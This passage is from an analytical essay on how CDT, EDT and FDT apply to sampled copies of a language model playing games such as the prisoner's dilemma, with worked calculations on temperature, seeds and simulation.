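$$U(\text{Aleppo})=10x,\qquad U(\text{Damascus})=10(1-x),\qquad U(\text{coin})=5-\Delta$$

The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, and that city is always worth more than the coin toss. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the toss. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong, because people who choose a city themselves almost always die, while people who buy the toss survive half the time.

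EDT recommends tossing the coin, and so does FDT, according to Soares and Levinstein, who treat Death as running a copy of your decision procedure. The copy picks whichever city your procedure picks, but it can't reproduce the toss.

CDT's defenders ask why Death can foresee your decision but not the coin. An agent who follows CDT keeps changing her mind, because the more she leans towards a city, the more likely it is that Death is there. She ends up evenly balanced, and something has to break the tie. To her, that tie-break looks just like a free coin toss. A blog post replying to Ahmed, also called *Dicing with death*, works out how each theory does on average, depending on what Death can predict:

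| Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the top two rows, and Ahmed's argument depends on Death predicting only the tie-break. The post accepts that this case is awkward for CDT but argues that CDT does not recommend staying undecided. An undecided agent would certainly die, so going to either city would look better than indecision, and no choice is stable. The post suggests that decision theory may give no recommendation here, or that it could rank the unstable options, in which case paying for the coin would rank highest.

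The table applies to a language model if we treat the sampler as the tie-break and an outside random-number tool as the merchant's coin. If an opponent has the weights but not the seed, a model with even odds gains nothing by paying for the tool. If the opponent also has the seed, or knows that the operator uses greedy decoding, the model is in Ahmed's case and the tool is worth a fee. The same weights, with the same scores, can be in either case.

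Lu doubts that Ahmed's case is coherent. Lu argues that Death could simulate your deliberation only up to the point where the options are evenly balanced, because the final step looks random even to you. This objection is weak when the agent is software, because anyone with the weights, prompt, settings and seed can reproduce the tie-break as well as the deliberation before it, even though the model itself can't foresee the tie-break.

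### Learning the odds or learning the draw

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate an AI opponent. They assume that the simulator learns the opponent's exact action, including the result of any randomisation, and note that whether this makes sense depends on the setting. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from a weaker kind of simulation that reveals only the probabilities of the opponent's actions.

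Their example is a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. An opponent who simulates the robot wins every game if the simulation reveals the draw, but gains nothing from learning only the odds. Someone with a language model's weights, prompt and sampling settings can work out the odds of a one-token choice, but also needs the seed to predict the draw. Under greedy decoding, the odds are enough to predict the action because one token has probability one.

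A player can also benefit from being predictable. In the 2024 paper's trust game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either cooperate or steal the money. If it cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. Without simulation, Alice refuses because Bob would gain more by stealing. She can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot.

If simulation reveals the draw, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice usually simulates and occasionally lends blindly. With these payoffs, the robot steals 2% of the time, Alice makes $17,600 on average and Bob makes $20,000. If simulation reveals only the odds, Alice would still lend to a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, so Bob has no reason to offer 100%. By the same reasoning, he keeps lowering the probability to about 83.3%, where Alice gains nothing on average by lending. She then can't recover the $2,000 cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate,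 and in the only equilibrium she refuses to lend.

An operator in Bob's position who has already shared the weights could therefore earn more trust by revealing the seed than by revealing the temperature. But the 2023 paper warns that the other party may alter the agent after sharing its code, and a seed is even easier to change.

In other games, both players are better off if the draw stays hidden. The 2023 paper describes two people who could start a business together. One would protect the profits with a random password of four characters, each with 26 possible values. If the partner knows only the odds, they have one chance in 456,976 of guessing the password and go to jail for a wrong guess, so the money is safe. If the partner can learn which password was drawn, they will steal the money. The first person expects this and never agrees to the business.

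Bob could also play rock-paper-scissors by choosing at random among three robots, each of which always plays the same move. Either kind of simulation then reveals the move. A model that gets a fresh seed for each game is like the robot that randomises. A model with a fixed seed, even one that its operator picked at random, is like one of the three single-move robots if we count the seed as part of the model. Every move has a probability of one third in both cases, but with a fixed seed the random choice happens before the opponent can run a simulation rather than after.

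### Seventy wordings out of a hundred

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but a model's behaviour can still vary with the wording of the prompt. Suppose an operator writes 100 rewordings of one prisoner's dilemma, and a model at T = 0 cooperates on 70 of them. The model's frequency of cooperation across the rewordings is 0.7, but it does not mix on any single prompt.

A second model, sampled at T = 1, might have a 70% chance of cooperating on every wording. Running each wording once could easily give 70 cooperations for both models. Running each wording twice would tell them apart, because the greedy model would never change its answer, while the sampled one would change it on about 42 of the 100 wordings.

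The reading of a mixed strategy as frequencies in a population still applies to the greedy model, with the wordings as the population. An opponent who knows that the model cooperates on 70 of the 100 wordings, but hasn't seen the prompt, can also reasonably expect cooperation with probability 70%. The wording then acts as private information, as in Harsanyi's purification. The idea of a deliberate gamble doesn't apply, because nothing in the model fixes the rate at 0.7, and a different set of 100 rewordings might give 0.5 or 0.9. Whoever writes the prompt can also choose the action by choosing the wording.

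The share of prompt versions in which greedy decoding plays an action can differ from that action's average probability under sampling. Foster, who showed that pooled shares near one half can hide pure choices, also reports results for each prompt version. In one set of games with the largest prize, Qwen3.8 answered with a single letter at T = 1 and played Top between 35% and 95% of the time, depending on the version, averaging 67.3%. Top was the more common answer in 10 of the 12 versions, so if those counts reflect the model's probabilities, greedy decoding would play Top in 83.3% of versions. This figure is rough because several versions were too close to even for 40 replies to show which answer was more likely.

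A copy of the greedy model that receives the identical prompt does the same thing, apart from occasional numerical noise. It cooperates on the 70 wordings where the first copy cooperates and defects on the other 30, so a forecast of "70% likely to cooperate" doesn't describe its behaviour on any single wording. If each copy gets its own randomly chosen wording, their choices match only 58% of the time. Average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma are 0.7 points per copy whether or not the copies share a wording. But if the same 70–30 split applied to the two taxis' choice of passengers, independently chosen wordings would raise greedy copies' chance of covering both jobs from zero to 42%, the same as at T = 1.

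## Which distribution should a model attribute to its copies?

A model needs another copy's deployed distribution to predict what that copy will do. To choose its own action, it also needs to know how the other copy's behavior would differ if the model decided differently. Their behavior is connected through the scores, which copies share at any temperature. It therefore seems best to say that the copies share a decision about the scores, and each copy's sampler turns that decision into its own probabilities. CDT, EDT and FDT use this connection differently, and under EDT a change in temperature alone can reverse the advice on whether to cooperate.

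Few authors have considered copies that choose by sampling. The uncited arguments and figures below apply the published theories and the sampling formula to a choice determined by a single token.

### Four candidates

The argument for attributing the raw distribution to copies is that they all have it. A copy that knows the others have its weights and prompt can conclude that they compute the same scores, even if it knows nothing about their operators. Strictly, though, the copies share only the scores, and converting them to probabilities at T = 1 is a convention.

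The argument for the deployed distribution is simpler, because copies' actions are sampled from it and the points they gain or lose depend on those actions. Over thousands of runs, a copy's actions will occur at about the deployed rate, and a forecast based on the raw rate will stay wrong. But a copy may not know the others' settings, and copies running at different temperatures don't share a deployed distribution.

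A third option is to attribute the most likely action and treat everything else as noise. An experimenter who records only a model's top token in effect does this. Temperature never changes which of two tokens is more likely, so all copies get the same answer, whatever their temperature. The example of the mouse on the slippery ice somewhat supports this option, since the mouse's policy was to go right even though it often slid left. The method works badly when the most likely actions have similar probabilities or when a rare action matters, as in the Platonia dilemma.

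The two-part answer treats the model's scores as its decision and the sampler as a known mechanism that turns the decision into an action. Two copies with the same scores have therefore made the same decision even if they are sampled at different temperatures, though they may act differently. For the scores to count as a decision, they need only respond to the reasons for and against an action, as they would if a better argument for cooperating made "Cooperate" more likely. The model doesn't have to pick a number such as 70%, so the scores can count as a decision even though models are poor at producing odds on request.

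### Testing them at two temperatures

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, cooperating costs a copy one point and gives the other copy two. A copy that cooperates at rate a, against a copy that cooperates at rate b, therefore earns on average

$$2b-a$$

Suppose two copies each have a raw cooperation rate of 70%. One operator runs the first at T = 1, which leaves its rate at 70%, and another runs the second at T = 0.5, which raises its rate to 84.5%. The first copy earns 0.99 points and the second earns 0.56. The table compares these results with what a copy would predict under each attribution.

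| What the copy attributes to both | Expected by the copy at T = 1 | Expected by the copy at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The raw distribution | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Its own deployed distribution | 0.700 | 0.845 |
| The most likely action | 1 | 1 |
| Each copy's own deployed distribution | 0.990 | 0.555 |

Only the last row is right. The mistake in the second row is easy to make. A model accepts that the deployed probabilities are what count, but then assumes that its copies have the same deployed probabilities as it does.

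The two-part answer also gives the forecast in the last row, and it shows which changes would affect both copies and which would affect only one. Someone who knew only the deployed rates of 70% and 84.5% couldn't tell these apart. If the copies' raw cooperation rate rose to 80%, their deployed rates would rise to 80% and 94.1%, and they would earn 1.08 and 0.66 points. If instead the second operator raised the temperature to 1, only the second copy's rate would change.

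Older models also behaved partly alike and partly differently across temperatures. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. For each model, the results at different temperatures correlated at 0.97 or higher, so the model responded to friendlier opponents in much the same way at each setting. But as the temperature fell, the relationship between GPT-3.5's cooperation rate and its opponent's changed from a roughly straight line to an S-shaped curve. The log-odds rule would produce that change in a one-token choice, because a lower temperature pushes rates away from one half.

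When a model writes several words before it acts, its raw action distribution isn't enough to predict how likely each action is at another temperature. A copy could still estimate those probabilities from sample runs at that temperature, if it had any.

### What each theory treats as the choice

Yudkowsky and Soares write the three decision theories as three ways to calculate the expected value of an option. In slightly simplified notation, with V for the value of the outcome, A for the agent's act and F for the output of its decision function, the agent picks the option x with the highest value of

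$$\text{CDT: } E[V\mid do(A=x)]\qquad \text{EDT: } E[V\mid A=x]\qquad \text{FDT: } E[V\mid do(F=x)]$$

EDT's formula conditions on the act, updating every belief as if the agent had just learned that it acted that way. The "do" in CDT's formula sets the act directly and changes only what the act causes. FDT's formula applies the same operation to the function's output, so everything that depends on the function changes too.

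These formulas don't settle what counts as the act, or the output, of a model that samples. It could be the scores, in which case the sampler belongs to the model's surroundings. It could also be the printed word, in which case the sampler is part of the decision procedure. For two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, the advice is as follows:

| Theory | The choice is the scores | The choice is the printed word |
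|---|---|---|
| CDT | Defect | Defect |
| FDT | Cooperate | Depends on whether the agent chooses for one random number or for all of them |
| EDT | Cooperate | Depends on the temperature and on how well the copy knows its own odds |

### CDT and the other copy's rate

An agent following CDT treats the other copy's rate b as something it can't influence. With b fixed, 2b − a is highest when a is 0, so the agent defects. At any temperature, it chooses "Defect" if it chooses the word, and makes "Defect" as likely as it can if it chooses the scores.

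The distribution that a CDT agent attributes to the other copy can still matter in other games. Suppose that in a stag hunt, going for the stag earns 4 points if both players do it and nothing otherwise, while going for a hare always earns 3. The stag is the better choice if the other copy goes for it more than 75% of the time. Two copies that initially lean 70–30 towards the stag and run at T = 0.5 would each be right to expect the other to go for it with probability 84.5%, which gives the stag an expected value of 3.38 points. If they used the raw 70%, they would value it at 2.8 and both switch to hares. Either forecast would be self-fulfilling, and the copies would earn 4 points each with the first and 3 with the second.

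One objection to treating the printed token as a CDT agent's act is that the model can't choose that token directly and can only make it more or less likely. This rarely matters in a choice between two tokens, because the best token to print is also the best one to make more likely. It matters more in a long argument that one unlucky draw could spoil, because a model that ignored the sampler would overestimate its chance of finishing. CDT's defenders can accept this and count the scores as the act, with the draws among its effects.

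The best-known objection to CDT applies to both placements. It involves two deterministic programs that receive identical inputs, so if one cooperates, the other does too, as a matter of logic. A CDT agent that thinks its twin has a 1% chance of cooperating values cooperation at −0.98 points and defection at 0.02. But cooperating would bring it 1 point and defecting would bring it 0, so it has no reason to expect either of the values it compares.

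Sampling gives defenders of CDT a partial reply. Two copies that independently cooperate 70% of the time make different choices in 42% of games, so one can defect while the other cooperates, which is impossible for the deterministic pair. But this reply applies only to the sampled choices. If the weights, prompts and settings match, the copies' rates can't differ, so a CDT agent that imagines lowering its own rate while the other stays at 70% is again imagining something impossible. A defender of CDT can answer that the shared weights fixed the other copy's rate before either run began, and that neither copy causes the other to do anything. The theories disagree about whether that answer is enough.

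### FDT and the random number

FDT works most naturally when the decision function excludes the sampler. The function turns the prompt into scores, and two samplers, possibly at different temperatures, turn those scores into actions. When an FDT agent imagines different scores, it therefore imagines both copies' action probabilities changing. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scores cooperation as far above defection as it can, and each copy's payoff approaches 1 point even if one runs at T = 1 and the other at T = 0.5.

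If the sampler is inside the function, the function takes a prompt and a random number and returns a word. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent respond to each observation by considering the function's output for that particular input. Suppose one copy's number is 0.72 and the other's is 0.31. Changing the output for 0.72 doesn't change the output for 0.31, so each copy would treat the other's action as fixed and defect. The random numbers have nothing to do with the game, yet they would remove the connection between the copies' choices that FDT was designed to preserve.

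In a footnote to their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. They say this makes no difference to the problems in their paper but does in some problems with several agents. The game between sampled copies seems to be one of these. A policy here would assign an action to every random number, as in "cooperate below 0.7", and both copies would have the same policy whatever numbers they drew. Such a policy is a mixed strategy, and the best one in this game is to cooperate for every number.

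Putting the sampler inside the function still attributes too much control to the model. If the temperature were another input, a policy could be to cooperate at T = 0.5 and defect at T = 2. A real model's scores can't depend on the temperature this way unless the prompt reveals it, because the software applies the temperature after the model computes the scores. Keeping the sampler outside the function therefore describes the model's actual options better.

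A deeper objection comes from *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so imagining another output, as FDT requires, means imagining that mathematics is different. The referee points out that in an ordinary proof by contradiction, anything follows from a false mathematical assumption. If FDT's suppositions work that way, an agent could conclude that its twin would cooperate, defect or do both.

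In a language model, the problem is that frozen weights give one set of scores for a given prompt, up to numerical noise, so supposing that they give another is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though it may be true. They regard the difficulty as technical, but also say that working out what depends on a function's output may be the largest open problem for their theory.

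The referee asks why an FDT agent doesn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Such agents are possible, so the supposition involves no mathematical falsehood. It also suits copies of a language model rather well. A model could suppose that it is the kind of model that gives "Cooperate" a raw probability of 90%, as a model with some other set of weights would. The supposition would extend to its copies, because they have the same weights, but not to their temperatures, because operators set those. This gives the two-part answer.

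The referee doesn't draw that conclusion, and calls FDT's advice to cooperate with a twin insane. The referee suggests that if we want agents that cooperate, we can build CDT agents that care about others. If a copy values the other's points more than half as much as its own, it does better by cooperating in this game whatever the other does. It then doesn't need to attribute any distribution to its copies here, though it still would in the stag hunt.

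### EDT and the news of one's own action

If an EDT agent's act is its scores, it would prefer scores that lean as far as possible towards cooperation. A copy that learned its own scores would know exactly what scores the other has, and at a shared temperature both would cooperate at the same rate p and earn p points each.

One could object that a model never observes its scores. It learns what it has done by reading the word the sampler printed, and that word is often only weak evidence about the scores. A defender can reply that we think of people as making decisions even though they don't observe their neurons. The reply is stronger for a model that reasons in writing, because it can state a conclusion before the final draw.

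The other placement treats the printed word as the act. Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so under EDT she should take the $1. Doing so makes her belief true, but taking the $1 looks wise only because she holds that belief.

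Random draws can have the same effect as the ray. A copy that is sure it has a 99% chance of defecting will regard a printed "Cooperate" as an unlikely draw that reveals nothing about the other copy. Since cooperating also lowers its payoff by a point, EDT advises against it. Treating a change in the scores as the act helps, because that change comes before the draw and can't be a fluke of the sampler. It doesn't help an agent that is certain what its scores are, since EDT can't evaluate an option the agent is certain it won't take.

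### What Kimi K2.6 learned from playing its copies

The August 2026 LessWrong post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment with sampled copies of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which was trained further on games that mostly had the payoffs used here. The post's premise is that two copies with the same weights and prompt have effectively the same probability of cooperating. This is a safe assumption for the raw distribution, but it holds for the deployed distribution only if the copies' sampling settings also match.

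The software sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each one by the average points it would earn against the other 15. If 90% of a large group cooperate, a cooperator scores 0.8, a defector scores 1.8, and the group averages 0.9. Training reinforces answers that score above the average, so it favours defection. In effect, this scoring treats each sampled answer as the choice and holds the others fixed, as CDT does.

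After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. According to the post, its environment is highly simplified, and developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

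In the published reasoning, Kimi also tries out different attributions for itself. In one game, two stallholders at a fair had to hold their price or slash it, and the prompt said only that the other vendor was another instance with the same weights reading the same sheet. In an answer from the first training step, Kimi reasoned that the two instances were deterministic and would therefore match. It noticed that their random seeds might differ, which might make slashing safer, but dismissed this because the prompt stressed identical weights. Halfway through training, another answer allowed for sampling and concluded that the copies would still "converge to the same probabilistic choice". That is true if their settings match, but the answer then treated the copies' actions as certain to match too. Two copies that each choose the same action with 70% probability, sampling independently, will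 disagree 42% of the time.

### How much does one action reveal?

A copy that doesn't know its own cooperation rate can learn something about it from its own action. The Kimi post gives a rule for when that evidence is strong enough for EDT to recommend cooperating, with the printed action as the act. Let the copies' shared rate have mean m and variance v in the copy's own estimation, and let each copy draw independently. Averaging over the possible rates gives the chance that the other copy cooperates:

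$$P(\text{other cooperates}\mid \text{I cooperate})=m+\frac{v}{m}$$

$$P(\text{other cooperates}\mid \text{I defect})=m-\frac{v}{1-m}$$

The difference between the two is v/(m(1 − m)). A copy gains 2 points if the other cooperates and loses 1 point by cooperating itself, so EDT recommends cooperating when this difference is greater than one half. Since m(1 − m) is the variance of a single action, uncertainty about the rate must account for more than half of that variance. If m is one half, v must exceed 0.125.

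A copy that has measured its rate exactly learns nothing new from its own action, so under EDT it should defect. A copy that is sure its rate is either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which, should cooperate, because its action reveals what the other copy will do. A copy that considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely should defect, because the variance of that distribution is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is below the threshold.

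The post doesn't discuss temperature, but its rule extends to it. Assume that a copy considers every raw rate r equally likely, and that both copies run at the same known temperature. At T = 1 the deployed rate equals r and the variance is 1/12. At T = 0.5 the deployed rate is

$$d=\frac{r^2}{r^2+(1-r)^2}$$

Substituting u = 2r − 1, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, turns this into

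$$d-\frac12=\frac{u}{1+u^2}$$

The mean of d is still one half, by symmetry, so its variance is the average of the square of this expression:

$$\int_0^1\frac{u^2}{(1+u^2)^2}\,du=\frac{\pi}{8}-\frac14=\frac{\pi/2-1}{4}\approx 0.143$$

This exceeds 0.125, so under EDT the copy should now cooperate. A lower temperature pushes most of the possible rates towards 0 or 1, which makes a single action more informative, even though the copy has no more information about its scores than before.

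| Shared temperature | Variance explained by the unknown rate | Other cooperates if I do | Other cooperates if I defect | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 57.1% | 42.9% | Defect |
| 1 | 33% | 66.7% | 33.3% | Defect |
| 0.5 | 57% | 78.5% | 21.5% | Cooperate |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | Cooperate |

The advice changes from cooperating to defecting as the temperature rises past about 0.62, just above the 0.6 that some publishers recommend for their reasoning models. A copy at T = 0.5 that attributed the raw distribution to itself and the other copy would use the row for T = 1 and defect, expecting 0.67 points. At the correct temperature, the same theory gives an expected 0.43 points for defecting and 0.57 for cooperating.

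A more general form of the post's rule compares the covariance of the two copies' actions with the variance of one's own. If one copy runs at T = 1 and the other at T = 0.5, the covariance is 0.107, which is 43% of the variance, so both copies should defect. A copy at T = 0.5 can therefore need to know both temperatures to work out what EDT recommends.

These results assume that the copy considers every raw rate equally likely. If it considered every deployed rate equally likely instead, the deployed rate would have a variance of 1/12 at any positive temperature, and the copy would always defect. Neither assumption is obviously correct. A model that knows only that it shares unfamiliar scores with its copies might reasonably consider every raw rate equally likely, but a model that has seen records of its own behaviour in many games has evidence about the deployed rate.

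### When nobody has told the copies the temperature

If copies don't know the temperature, they can still ask which shared raw rate does best on average over the settings they may face. That suits an FDT agent, or an EDT agent whose act is its scores. Developers could use the same calculation when they train a model, whichever theory is right. With w(T) as the probability of each temperature and p(r, T) as the deployed rate it produces, copies that share one unknown temperature should choose the r that maximises

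$$\sum_T w(T)\,\text{payoff}\big(p(r,T)\big)$$

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, making r as close to 1 as possible is best at every temperature. When two copies must take different jobs, the best r is one half. The model does not need to know the temperature in either game.

The version of the prisoner's dilemma with a 5-point reward for a lone defector is harder, because the best shared cooperation rate is two thirds. Suppose the copies share a temperature that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. A raw rate of two thirds would be optimal at T = 1 but become 80% at T = 0.5, and the copies would average 1.307 points. The best compromise is a raw rate of about 60.5%, which is slightly too low at T = 1 and slightly too high at T = 0.5. It averages 1.326 points, close to the 1.333 that copies could earn if they knew the temperature.

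Copies do better if their temperatures are independent. Each copy's action is then a single draw from the average of the two deployed distributions, so only that average matters. A raw rate of 61.5% gives deployed rates of 61.5% and 71.8%. These average two thirds, so the copies earn the full 1.333 points.

The difference is much larger in the Platonia dilemma, where twenty copies that share one unknown temperature can succeed at most 23.7% of the time. If each copy's temperature is instead drawn independently, with 0.5 and 1 equally likely, the copies can use a raw sending rate of about 9.0%. The rate stays at 9.0% for copies at T = 1 and falls to about 1.0% for copies at T = 0.5, so the average is 5%. The group then succeeds 37.7% of the time, the same as if every copy knew its temperature.

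When the copies' temperatures are independent, a copy can attribute the average deployed distribution to each of the others. When the copies share one temperature, it has to consider each possible temperature separately, because they will all act too often or all act too rarely. Runs started by one business are likely to share a temperature. Runs started by unrelated businesses are closer to independent, although many operators may use the same recommended value.

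Telling each copy its own temperature would change what the copies have in common. In the Platonia dilemma, a copy at T = 0.5 should have a raw sending rate of 18.7%, while a copy at T = 1 should have 5%. If the copies could manage this, their raw distributions would differ but their deployed distributions would match. Their shared decision would be a rule for setting the scores at each temperature, and a copy that attributed its own raw distribution to the others would be wrong about every copy running at the other temperature.
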